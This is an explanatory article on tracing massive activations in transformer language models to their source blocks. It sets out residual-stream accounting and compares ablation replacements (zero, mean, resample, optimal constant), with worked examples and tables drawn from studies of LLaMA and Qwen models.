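# Locating the source of massive activations in transformer language models by ablation

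## Massive activations and the idea of finding their source by ablation

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that it revises at each layer. In many models, a handful of these numbers grow to hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, on one or two tokens and always at the same few places in the vector. Researchers call these values massive activations. They tend to appear abruptly, early in the network, which suggests that some particular part produces them. One way to look for that part is ablation, which means disabling pieces of the network one at a time and checking whether the extreme values still appear.

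### How a transformer carries a value forward

A lookup table gives every token its starting vector. The coordinates of the vector are its channels, and LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has 2,048 of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Neither block overwrites what it receives. It computes a correction and adds it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write this as

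$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

where $H_i$ holds the vectors of all tokens as they enter block $i$, and $F_i$ is whatever that block computes. The running sum is the residual stream, and its content at a given depth is the hidden state.

RMSNorm (root mean square normalisation) rescales a token's vector to a standard size before a block reads it. For a vector $x$ with $d$ channels, the normalised value in channel $c$ is

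$$n_c = \frac{w_c \, x_c}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}}$$

with $w_c$ a factor learned in training for that channel and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The block works on this rescaled copy, while the stream itself keeps its original size. So normalisation limits what a block takes in (in LLaMA-3.2-1B no channel can exceed $\sqrt{2048}$, about 45, before the learned factors apply) but does nothing to shrink a large number already in the stream.

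Tokens exchange information only in the attention blocks. Each block computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, then scores each token's query against the keys of that token and the tokens before it. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The block uses the weights to average the value vectors, and builds its output from the result. Each block runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

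The feed-forward network (FFN) treats each token separately. Most current models use a gated design called SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

Two weight matrices project the normalised input $h$ into a wider space. The first projection passes through SiLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The network then multiplies the two results entry by entry ($\odot$), and a third matrix mixes the products back down into the channels of the stream. Because both factors come from the same input, doubling a strong input can roughly quadruple the output. Attention has no comparable step because it averages. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward blocks were the main producers of massive activations in the Llama and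 Qwen models they examined.

What happens to a large value once a block has added it follows from writing the sum out in full:

$$H_{i+1} = H_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_j))$$

If an early block adds 2,000 to one channel of a token's hidden state, that amount remains in every later hidden state of that token unless a later block adds about −2,000 to the same channel. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the middle blocks contribute amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activations, so the values barely change until one or a few blocks near the end cancel them. An extreme value at layer 20 is therefore not evidence that layer 20 helped produce it.

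### What counts as massive

The term "massive activations" and the usual criterion for them come from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). An activation here is a single number in a hidden state. It is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in that hidden state. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2, so the largest was about 13,000 times the median. Sun and colleagues describe the criterion as loose. For example, the fifth-largest magnitude, 156.9, exceeds 100 and is nearly 800 times the median, but they count at most four massive activations in this model.

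Massive activations occur in regular locations. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in only two channels, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token, whatever that token is. Mixtral-8x7B also has them on some ordinary words, such as "and" and "of". Their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. It is present by the end of layer 2 and stays nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero destroys the model's ability to predict text.

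Researchers already knew about oversized coordinates before 2024. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet and found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the standard measures of similarity between token vectors. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for over 99% of the expected similarity between two random tokens. They also ran an early ablation, setting one dimension at a time to zero, and found that the dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

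A year later, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, described "outlier features". These are channels whose values reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of token positions. In models of about 6.7 billion parameters, they affected every layer, and about 150,000 outlying values per sequence occurred in only six channels.

An outlier feature is a whole channel with large values across many tokens, while a massive activation is one number on one token, so an explanation of one may not explain the other. Sun and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the 2022 criterion to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features, respectively, none of which was a channel that carries massive activations. Engineers who compress models make the same distinction, and *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) treats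 "systematic" and "massive" outliers as separate problems.

### Attention sinks, and why the source matters in practice

Tokens with massive activations usually also receive a large share of attention. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) noticed that models direct much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens carry no useful meaning. They named such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one. A head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them.

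Their experiment concerned the cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. When Llama-2-13B kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks still gave 5.60, which is strong evidence that their position mattered more than their content.

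Massive activations and attention sinks are closely linked in standard models. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onward, one layer after those activations appear. But Sun and colleagues (2026) report that changes to the architecture can suppress massive activations while the sinks remain, and they treat the pairing as a by-product of design choices. Their finding implies that a test for one does not necessarily test for the other.

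Practical interest in massive activations comes mostly from people who want models to run on less memory. Quantisation stores numbers at low precision, and the common eight-bit method multiplies every number by 127 divided by the largest magnitude present, then rounds to a whole number. If the LLaMA2-7B hidden state above were quantised this way with a single scale, its largest value of 2,622 would make each step worth about 20.6, and anything smaller than 10.3 would round to zero. The hundredth-largest magnitude is 10.6, so only about a hundred of the roughly 40,000 numbers would stay nonzero. Real systems quantise the inputs to matrix multiplications, usually after normalisation, so the exact loss of precision differs, but very large values still leave less precision for the rest.

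Giving each token its own scale confines most of the harm to the tokens with massive activations. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compares quantised models with models that received random noise of the same size in each channel. At eight bits, per-token scaling was no worse than the noise, while a single shared scale gave a perplexity about 31 times higher. The paper attributes part of that gap to the massive activation at the first position. Separate scales do not protect the affected token itself. *PhaseQuant* (2026) reports that at four bits, the extreme values take up so much of the token's range that its ordinary features are lost.

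The cache has a related problem, because the keys and values of sink tokens differ in size from those of other tokens. Su and Yuan (2025), in *KVSink*, quantised the cache of LLaMA2-7B with scales fixed in advance, and found that leaving the sink tokens out cut the error by up to 81% for keys and 68% for values. Methods that drop cache entries to save space also have to keep the sink tokens. Sinks can occur beyond the first position, so *RotateKV* (2025) uses massive activations to find them and keeps those tokens at full precision.

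All these remedies work around the extreme values after they exist. Someone who knew which component produced them could protect that component when compressing the model, or try to train a model that never develops extreme values.

### Ablation as a lesion study

Neuroscientists have long learned about brain regions by studying damage. If an animal or a patient loses a region and can then no longer do something, the region presumably had a part in doing it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) directly compares this with ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's output while the model runs, perhaps with zeros or an average, and looks at what changes. Ablation is much easier to control in a network than in a brain, because an experimenter can silence one block for one token, leave everything else alone, and rerun the identical input with the block restored.

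Ablation tests whether the extreme value would still have appeared if a given component had not produced its output. Let $a$ be the value in the affected channel of the affected token in a normal run, and let $a_{j \leftarrow r}$ be the value in the same place when the model runs on the same text with the output of component $j$ fixed at a chosen replacement $r$. In the second run, all components after $j$ compute from the altered stream. If $a$ is 2,600 and $a_{j \leftarrow r}$ is 0.5, the extreme value depended on component $j$, at least for that text and that replacement.

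Like a lesion study, ablation can show that a massive activation depends on a block without showing that it came from that block. Suppose the attention block in layer 1 adds something to the residual stream that makes the FFN in layer 2 produce an enormous output. Zeroing either block would remove the massive activation, although only the FFN added a large number to the stream.

### Three questions about the source

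Papers on the origin of massive activations often conflate questions that call for different experiments. One question is which block writes the value into the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can largely answer this by recording what each block adds. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, did so across several model families and located the jump in the FFN of a single early layer, after which the residual stream carries the value forward. Sun and colleagues (2026), however, count one or two such blocks per model, which they call step-up blocks.

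Shi and colleagues say that RMSNorm and the FFN jointly produce massive activations, which is reasonable as an account of why that block writes them. But this RMSNorm shapes the FFN's input and adds nothing to the residual stream itself, so it is relevant to explaining why the block writes a massive activation but not to finding which block does.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, study the trigger more directly. They found that in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token reaches the critical FFN with one channel at 8.8 and every other channel below 2 in magnitude. They then fed that FFN random vectors. Moving a vector's largest number into this channel produced massive activations, but moving it into either of two other channels did not. Testing the FFN in isolation excludes effects from the rest of the network, but it doesn't show which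 earlier component produced the value of 8.8.

The remaining question, what the value does afterwards, requires a different outcome measure. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the FFN's contribution to the first token in layer 1 of LLaMA3 8B. That token's vector is normally at least a hundred times larger than the others, but after the removal it stayed within a factor of two of their size. The share of heads treating the token as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero.

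Measurements of vector size help show where the massive activation comes from, and measurements of attention help show its effects. The effects are harder to establish with this design because the ablation deleted the FFN's entire output for that token, including the ordinary channels. The sinks could in principle have disappeared because of something other than the massive activation in that output.

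## Defining the outcome and tracing where it first appears

Before ablating any part of the model, a researcher has to define the outcome by choosing which number will represent the massive activation, on which token, and for what kind of input. The researcher then runs the intact model to see where in the network that number first becomes large, which narrows down the blocks worth testing.

### Ways of measuring a massive activation

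Write $h_{t,c}$ for the value in channel $c$ of token $t$'s hidden state. The most direct measure is the largest magnitude, $\max_c |h_{t,c}|$. Sun and colleagues (2024) also compare it with the median magnitude, as their criterion requires. Shi and colleagues follow the norm of the first token's whole vector, $\|h_t\| = \sqrt{\sum_c h_{t,c}^2}$, and Sun and colleagues (2026) plot the three largest channel magnitudes. Shi and colleagues also compute how unevenly a vector's size is spread over its $d$ channels:

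$$C_t = \sum_{c=1}^{d} \left( \frac{h_{t,c}^2}{\sum_k h_{t,k}^2} \right)^2$$

This concentration is 1 if a single channel holds everything and $1/d$ if all channels are equal.

The choice of measure matters little in an intact model, because the spike is large enough to raise every measure sharply, but the measures can disagree after an ablation. The table illustrates this with an invented token that has 100 channels, two at 2,000 and 1,000 and the other 98 at 0.2. It shows each measure for the intact token and after three changes that an ablation might cause.

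| | Largest magnitude | Ratio to median | Norm | Three largest | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,236 | 2,000; 1,000; 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Larger spike falls to 0.2 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000; 0.2; 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary channels rise to 20 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,245 | 2,000; 1,000; 20 | 0.67 |
| Same norm, spread evenly | 224 | 1 | 2,236 | 224; 224; 224 | 0.01 |

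When the larger spike disappears, the largest magnitude only halves and the concentration goes up. When the ordinary channels grow, both spikes stay the same, but the ratio drops below 1,000 and the token no longer meets the usual criterion. If the vector's size spreads evenly across the channels, the norm doesn't change, although no channel stands out any more. The ratio and the concentration also don't reflect absolute size, so dividing every number in the vector by a thousand would leave both unchanged.

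The same problems affect comparisons between real models. The largest activation that Sun and colleagues (2024) report for LLaMA2-7B is about twice the one for LLaMA2-13B (2,622 against 1,264). Relative to each model's median, it is about four times as large, because the median is 0.2 in LLaMA2-7B and 0.4 in LLaMA2-13B. A list of the three largest values can also omit a massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, which has up to four, and it includes a value of 51 that is not massive in LLaMA2-13B, which has only two.

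Magnitudes also omit the sign. The two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B average about +2,557 and −1,507, while both in LLaMA2-13B are negative, so searching that model for the largest signed value would miss them. For ablation, it is sensible to record both the signed value at the known token and channel and the largest magnitude anywhere in the hidden state. Without the second measurement, a spike that has moved could be counted as removed.

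Measuring the residual stream itself is also safer than measuring vectors computed from it. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) examines a robot-control model that takes in camera images and written instructions. From the second of the model's 18 layers to the last, one entry of the opening token's residual stream is 1,049 to 3,784 times the median. Yet the value vector that attention computes for the same token is unusually small, with a norm of 0.73 in the second layer, against medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens. Vectors taken after normalisation can mislead too. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3 models the normalised first token peaks in size at the layer where the massive activation emerges, but in Llama 3.1 and Mistral it keeps growing afterwards.

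### Choosing the input and the token to watch

Some tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, can put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Whether a model shows massive activations may depend on this token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) ran Google's Gemma models on a short text about summer and winter, with and without it. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B showed massive activations only with the BOS token. Three Gemma-3 models showed them either way, but they were much smaller without it. Someone who ablated a block of Gemma-2-2B and left out the BOS token would find no massive activation, and could easily attribute its absence to the ablation. Running the intact model on exactly the same input would show that it was already absent.

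Other models are less sensitive to the presence of a BOS token. Sun and colleagues (2024) left it out of their main experiments, then tested adding it. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations stayed at the same positions and in the same channels, but in Mixtral-8x7B some of them moved onto the BOS token.

The first token is the usual one to track. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Its hidden states at every layer therefore depend only on which token it is, not on the text that follows. If every input begins with the same BOS token, a single run is enough to record those states. Without a BOS token, the effective sample size is the number of different first tokens.

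Mao and colleagues chose random tokens to exclude the influence of meaning. They drew five strings of five tokens each from LLaMA-3.2-1B's vocabulary, without a BOS token; one string began with the Czech word "stejně". This is a good way to show that the massive activation doesn't need meaningful text, but it tests the first token in only five cases, with the other twenty tokens for comparison.

Finding massive activations on later tokens requires longer samples of real text. A string of five random tokens will rarely contain the full stop or line break on which LLaMA2-7B has its other massive activations. Sun and colleagues (2024) used 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. They found that LLaMA2-70B has massive activations on numerals such as "0" and "2", though only in some contexts. Further training can also change which tokens are affected. In Mixtral-8x7B, the massive activations on line breaks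 disappeared after the developers trained the model to follow instructions.

Because these tokens occur at different positions in different texts, averaging by position can hide their massive activations. If a full stop with an activation of 2,000 falls at position 12 in one text out of twenty, the average at position 12 is only about 100. It's better to find the affected token in each text before averaging.

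### Recording what each block adds

Once the token and channel are fixed, the residual sum reduces to a sum of ordinary numbers:

$$a_i = e + \sum_{j=1}^{i} f_j$$

Here $e$ is the token's value in the channel from the lookup table, $f_j$ is what block $j$ adds to that channel, and $a_i$ is the running total after block $i$. To trace a massive activation, a researcher runs the model once, saves each $f_j$ just before the addition and each $a_i$ just after it, and plots both against depth.

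Suppose that $e$ is zero and that seven blocks add 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 2,000, 0.5, −1.2 and −1,999. The running total is then 0.1, −0.2, 0, 2,000, 2,000.5, 1,999.3 and 0.3. The total is massive after the fourth, fifth and sixth blocks, but the individual outputs show that the fourth block wrote the massive activation, the fifth and sixth barely changed it, and the seventh removed it.

This accounting works for the value in a channel but not for norms, because the norm of a sum usually isn't the sum of the norms. If a block adds a vector of norm 10 to another of norm 10, the result can have any norm from 0 to 20, depending on their directions. So a jump in the norm identifies a layer to inspect, and the channel values show how much each block contributed.

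Rounding can also hide small updates. In float16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so adding 0.5 to a channel with value 2,600 has no effect. Part of a massive activation's apparent stability may therefore come from the number format, which is another reason to save each block's output before it is added to the residual stream.

### Rise, plateau and fall

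Sun and colleagues (2026) traced Llama and Qwen models in this way and found that in each model, massive activations rise sharply at the step-up blocks, stay high through a long plateau, and fall near the end. They call the late blocks that cancel the values "step-down blocks". Before the rise, the tokens that will carry massive activations have activations no larger than those of other tokens.

Attention and feed-forward (FFN) blocks share one numbering sequence, in which attention blocks have odd numbers and FFN blocks have even numbers. Halving an FFN block's number gives its layer, so block 14 is the FFN block of layer 7.

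| Model | Blocks | Step-up blocks | Layers of the step-up FFNs | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 2 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 4 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 4, 5 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 5 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 7 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 7 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is an FFN. The step-down blocks vary more. In four of the six models they include an attention block, and in Qwen3 14B the only one is the attention block of the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, which the table omits, the fall happens in the final FFN. The evidence that FFNs write massive activations is therefore much more consistent than the evidence that they also remove them.

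Shi and colleagues report that massive activations appear again on the first token in the last two layers, but do not explain why. This may be the same cancellation. A block that cancels a value of 2,000 has to output about −2,000, which would appear as a second spike in a plot of the size of block outputs. Distinguishing a cancellation from a new massive activation requires a trace that keeps the sign.

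Large activations don't always appear abruptly. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that they emerged early in GPT, Pythia 160M and image transformers. But in ResNet18, an older kind of image network without attention, large values grew a little with each layer and had no clear starting point, so a search for one responsible block would have no obvious target. According to the paper, when residual connections are removed, massive activations still emerge early but largely fail to spread to later layers. This supports the view that the plateau comes from the residual stream, not from later blocks regenerating the value.

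### A rule for detecting the block

Reading a plot by eye works when the jump is obvious. Mao and colleagues plotted the change in the three largest magnitudes from each layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B to the next, and found a single sharp jump at layer 2 and almost no change through the middle of the network. To treat several models alike, they also wrote down an explicit rule. Let $\bar{y}^{\,l}$ be the output of the FFN in layer $l$ for the first token, averaged over the input strings. The FFN counts as the source if

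$$\max_c |\bar{y}^{\,l}_c| > 100 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_c |\bar{y}^{\,l}_c| > 10 \cdot \mathrm{median}_c\, |\bar{y}^{\,l}_c|$$

This criterion resembles that of Sun and colleagues (2024), with two differences. It applies to the output of a single FFN rather than the accumulated hidden state, so it doesn't pick out every layer of the plateau. It also requires the largest output to be only 10 times the median, instead of about 1,000 times. The ratio requirement probably excludes few FFNs, since one whose largest output exceeds 100 can fail it only if its median output is at least 10.

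With layers renumbered from 1, the rule places the source in layer 2 of LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, in layer 3 of Ministral-3-3B, and in layer 5 of the 64-layer QwQ-32B. The LLaMA-2-7B result agrees with both earlier traces, although Mao and colleagues used strings of five random tokens and Sun and colleagues (2024) used long texts.

The rule has limitations that could matter in other models. It examines only FFNs, so it could never identify an attention block as the source. A step-down FFN would also pass, because its output is as large as a step-up FFN's, so one has to take the earliest match or check the sign. Averaging before applying the threshold can also hide variation between inputs. If an FFN produced 400 for one string in five and nothing for the rest, the average would be 80 and the rule would miss it. If it produced 400 for two of the five, the average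 would be 160 and the FFN would qualify, even though it produced nothing for the other three.

### Does the source depend on the input?

If massive activations came from different blocks on different inputs, we would learn little about the model as a whole from an ablation on one prompt. Shi and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-4B with commonsense questions, mathematical problems, logical reasoning and open-ended continuation, on inputs ranging from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. They plotted the norm of the first token at every layer, and in all cases it jumped at layer 7 and stayed nearly level through the middle of the network. They conclude that the location is a property of the model and doesn't depend on the task or input length.

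The conclusion is probably right, but the experiment is a weaker test of it than it appears. The first token attends only to itself, so only its identity could affect its norm, not the length of the input or any later text. The experiment therefore shows only that the layer stays the same across the first tokens of these prompts, which could vary because Qwen3-4B adds no BOS token of its own. Testing whether length and content affect the source would require measuring later tokens, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B.

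Shi and colleagues also located a single emergence layer in each of ten models. It was layer 2 in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, and layer 7 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B they report layer 4, while Sun and colleagues (2026) count step-up blocks in layers 4 and 5. Published layer numbers sometimes differ, partly because some papers report only the first large contribution and others report all of them.

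### What the trace leaves open

A trace identifies which block writes the massive activation into the residual stream, without any ablation. It also limits the search for earlier causes, because a block can only be affected by what comes before it. The candidates are the token's starting vector and the earlier blocks, of which there are three in Llama 2 7B and thirteen in Qwen3 14B.

A plot of the spike channel doesn't show which of the blocks before the step-up block matter. An earlier block that triggers the step-up block by adding 0.5 to some other channel looks the same on the plot as one that does nothing relevant. The only way to distinguish them is to change what the earlier block adds and check whether the massive activation still appears.

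A trace of the intact model also can't show whether another block would write the value if the first one didn't. Normalisation could hide such a backup. Suppose a token has 2,048 channels whose values have a root mean square of 0.5. If a block adds 2,000 to one channel, the root mean square rises to about 44, and after normalisation every other channel reaches the next block roughly 88 times smaller than before. A later FFN that responds to the same input pattern might therefore produce no large value only because the spike is already there. With the first block disabled, the pattern would reach that FFN at full strength. There is some reason to suspect a backup exists, because when Shi and colleagues removed the FFN from the emergence layer, large values still appeared on the first token in the middle layers before fading.

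## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

Testing for triggers and backups requires choosing which part of the model to change, what to replace it with, and whether to let the outputs of later blocks change in response. The choice of replacement matters far more for massive activations than for most other values in the network, and some standard replacements leave them unchanged.

### The target

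An ablation can replace anything from a whole layer to a single number. In the table, $r$ is the replacement, $t$ is a token, $c$ is a channel, and the arrow means "replace with".

| Target | Operation |
|---|---|
| Layer $l$ | $F_{2l-1,t} \leftarrow r$ and $F_{2l,t} \leftarrow r'$ (its attention and FFN outputs) |
| Block $i$ | $F_{i,t} \leftarrow r$ |
| Attention head $m$ | $o_{m,t} \leftarrow r$, where the attention block outputs $\sum_m o_{m,t}$ |
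| FFN neuron $n$ | $g_{n,t} \leftarrow r$, where the FFN outputs $\sum_n g_{n,t}\, d_n$ and $d_n$ is column $n$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ |
| Weight | $W_{uv} \leftarrow r$, usually zero |
| Channel | $h_{t,c} \leftarrow r$ for every token |
| Single activation | $h_{t,c} \leftarrow r$ for one token |

Large targets are quicker to search because there are fewer of them. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons. It makes sense to start with blocks and look at neurons or weights only inside a block that turns out to matter.

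Replacing a channel or a single activation changes the residual stream after a block has written the value, so the result is the same whichever block wrote it. This kind of experiment can show what a massive activation does, but it can't locate the source.

Ablating a weight affects every token, but ablating anything else also requires choosing which tokens to ablate it on. If the massive activation is on the first token, also ablating later tokens doesn't change its value, because the first token attends only to itself. The choice does matter for the massive activation on the full stop in LLaMA2-7B, because the full stop can attend to everything before it. It also matters for measures that depend on the whole text, such as perplexity.

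An ablation can also be partial. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into components and requires that the supposedly unimportant ones can be shrunk by any amount, even to zero, without changing the model's output. There are too many combinations to test, so the method draws some at random and uses gradient ascent to find others that change the output most. This is stricter than removing all of these components together, because the effects of two removals could cancel each other out.

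### The replacement

A transformer component has no neutral "off" value, so an ablation always has to replace the component's output with something. Let $f(x)$ be the component's normal output on text $x$, and $x'$ a different text. The last column of the table applies each option to the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, which averages 2,557, and assumes all values come from the spike token.

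| Replacement | Formula | What goes into the spike channel |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $r = 0$ | 0 |
| Mean | $r = \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$ | 2,557 |
| Resample | $r = f(x')$ | Another text's value, usually within a few hundred of 2,557 |
| Noise | $r = f(x) + \varepsilon,\ \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$ | The original value plus noise |
| Peak | $r$ = midpoint of the fullest bin in a histogram of $f$ | Probably close to 2,557 |
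| Optimal constant | $r = \arg\min_{r'} \mathbb{E}\, \mathcal{L}(M_{f \leftarrow r'}(X), M(X))$ | Probably close to 2,557 |

In the last formula, $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_{f \leftarrow r'}(X)$ is the prediction after the replacement, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Zero is the only replacement value that reliably removes the massive activation.

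Most advice on replacements comes from work on ordinary components, where researchers worry that replacing an output with zero does too much damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. A replacement deletes the information the component conveyed about the text, and the effect of this deletion is what the researcher wants to measure. A replacement can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". Later blocks then process the text as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

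"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" proposes replacing a component's output with whichever constant raises the model's loss the least. No other replacement that doesn't depend on the input text can do better on average, because the average loss over many replacements can't be lower than the loss from the best one. The paper tests this on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero did, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling.

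No formula gives the best constant directly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

Peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's value with its most common value, is simpler to compute. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama hypothesise that this is a default value, which the neuron leaves only when it detects something. When they ablated half the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Three kinds of resampling left it between 17.9% and 27.0%. The peak, the mean and zero gave similar results in Mistral because most of the neurons they studied have values centred on zero. With 90% of the neurons ablated in RoBERTa, however, zero did better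 than the peak, with an accuracy of 11.2% compared with 6.4%.

### Why massive activations are a special case

A spike channel on a spike token is not centred on zero. If a value $a$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across texts, replacing it with a constant $r$ changes it by an average squared amount of

$$\mathbb{E}[(a - r)^2] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - r)^2$$

The second term is zero when $r$ is the mean. With resampling, the replacement varies as much as the original, so the result is $2\sigma^2$. The table gives the square roots for two activations that Sun and colleagues (2024) measured in LLaMA2-7B over 100 texts.

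| Activation | Change with zero | Change with mean | Change with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (2,557 ± 141) | 2,561 | 141 | 199 |
| At the top 1% of magnitudes (−0.14 ± 0.6) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same experiment for the ordinary activation, but for the massive one, zero ablation causes a change 18 times larger than mean ablation does. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the value at all, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on the small variations from one text to another.

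This is a serious problem when the ablated block might be the source. If a researcher replaces the output of LLaMA2-7B's step-up FFN on the spike token with its mean, the replacement contains about 2,557 in the spike channel. The massive activation then appears as usual, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the FFN plays no part in producing it. If every text begins with the same BOS token, that token's hidden states never vary, so mean and resample ablation on it change nothing, whichever component the researcher picks.

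The result also depends on which tokens go into the mean. If one token in a 4,096-token text has a value of 2,557 in the spike channel, it adds only about 0.6 to that channel's mean over all tokens. Replacing a block's output in that channel with this mean is almost the same as zeroing it. Papers that report a "mean ablation" of massive activations therefore need to specify which tokens were averaged, as well as the dataset.

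Setting a channel to zero may not move it far enough from its normal value to have an effect. Mao and colleagues varied an input channel of the critical FFN in LLaMA-3.2-1B whose value on the first token is normally about 8.8. In the next layer, the first token normally receives 89% of the attention. It still did at every setting from −2.5 upwards, including zero, but its share dropped to about 46% at −7.5 and below. Mao and colleagues report that the massive activations followed the same pattern, present with the channel at +25 and gone at −25. The channel therefore has an influence that testing only zero would have missed, but its normal high value isn't necessary for the sink.

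### Total and direct effects

After an ablation, later blocks may add something different from usual. The total effect of a component includes these responses, and the direct effect leaves them out. For a value in the residual stream, both follow from the sum of block outputs. Let $f_k$ be what block $k$ normally adds to the spike channel, let $f'_k$ be what it adds after the ablation of block $j$, and let $r$ be the replacement in that channel. Then

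$$\underbrace{a - a_{j \leftarrow r}}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{(f_j - r)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k>j} (f_k - f'_k)}_{\text{through later blocks}}$$

Suppose the attention block in layer 1 adds 0.1 to the spike channel, and the FFN in layer 2 adds 2,600. If we zero the attention block's output, the FFN adds only 0.4. The attention block's direct effect is 0.1, but its total effect is 2,599.7.

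The direct and total effects can also differ for the FFN itself. Its direct effect is 2,600, but if removing it causes a later block to add an extra 400, its total effect is 2,200. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

Measuring block $j$'s direct effect on a value in the stream requires no ablation, because the trace already records $f_j$. Measuring its effect on other outcomes, such as the attention a token receives, does require ablation. The researcher can hold the other blocks at their normal outputs, or let only one later block receive the change. In the second case, block $k$ reads $H_k - F_j + r$ while every other block reads the normal stream. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this ablating an edge. When a node is ablated instead, every later component receives its new output.

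Removing a large spike shrinks the divisor in RMSNorm, which makes every other channel larger after normalisation. If attention then changes, the cause could be the missing spike or the larger values in the other channels. Keeping the divisor at its value from the unablated run separates the two effects.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a component tests whether the massive activation depends on it. If the activation disappears, the component was necessary for producing it on that input, given what replaced the component.

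Removing almost anything can damage a model, so a removal needs a comparison. Li and Subramani write $\mathrm{do}(S \leftarrow 0)$ for setting the outputs of a set of components $S$ to zero. They also remove a random set of the same size, with the same mix of attention heads and FFN parts, and compute

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

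If these accuracies are 60%, 20% and 80%, the necessity of $S$ is 0.5. When searching for the source of a massive activation, one can use the other blocks as the comparison. If zeroing any early block makes the spike disappear, its disappearance after zeroing one particular block is weak evidence that this block is the source.

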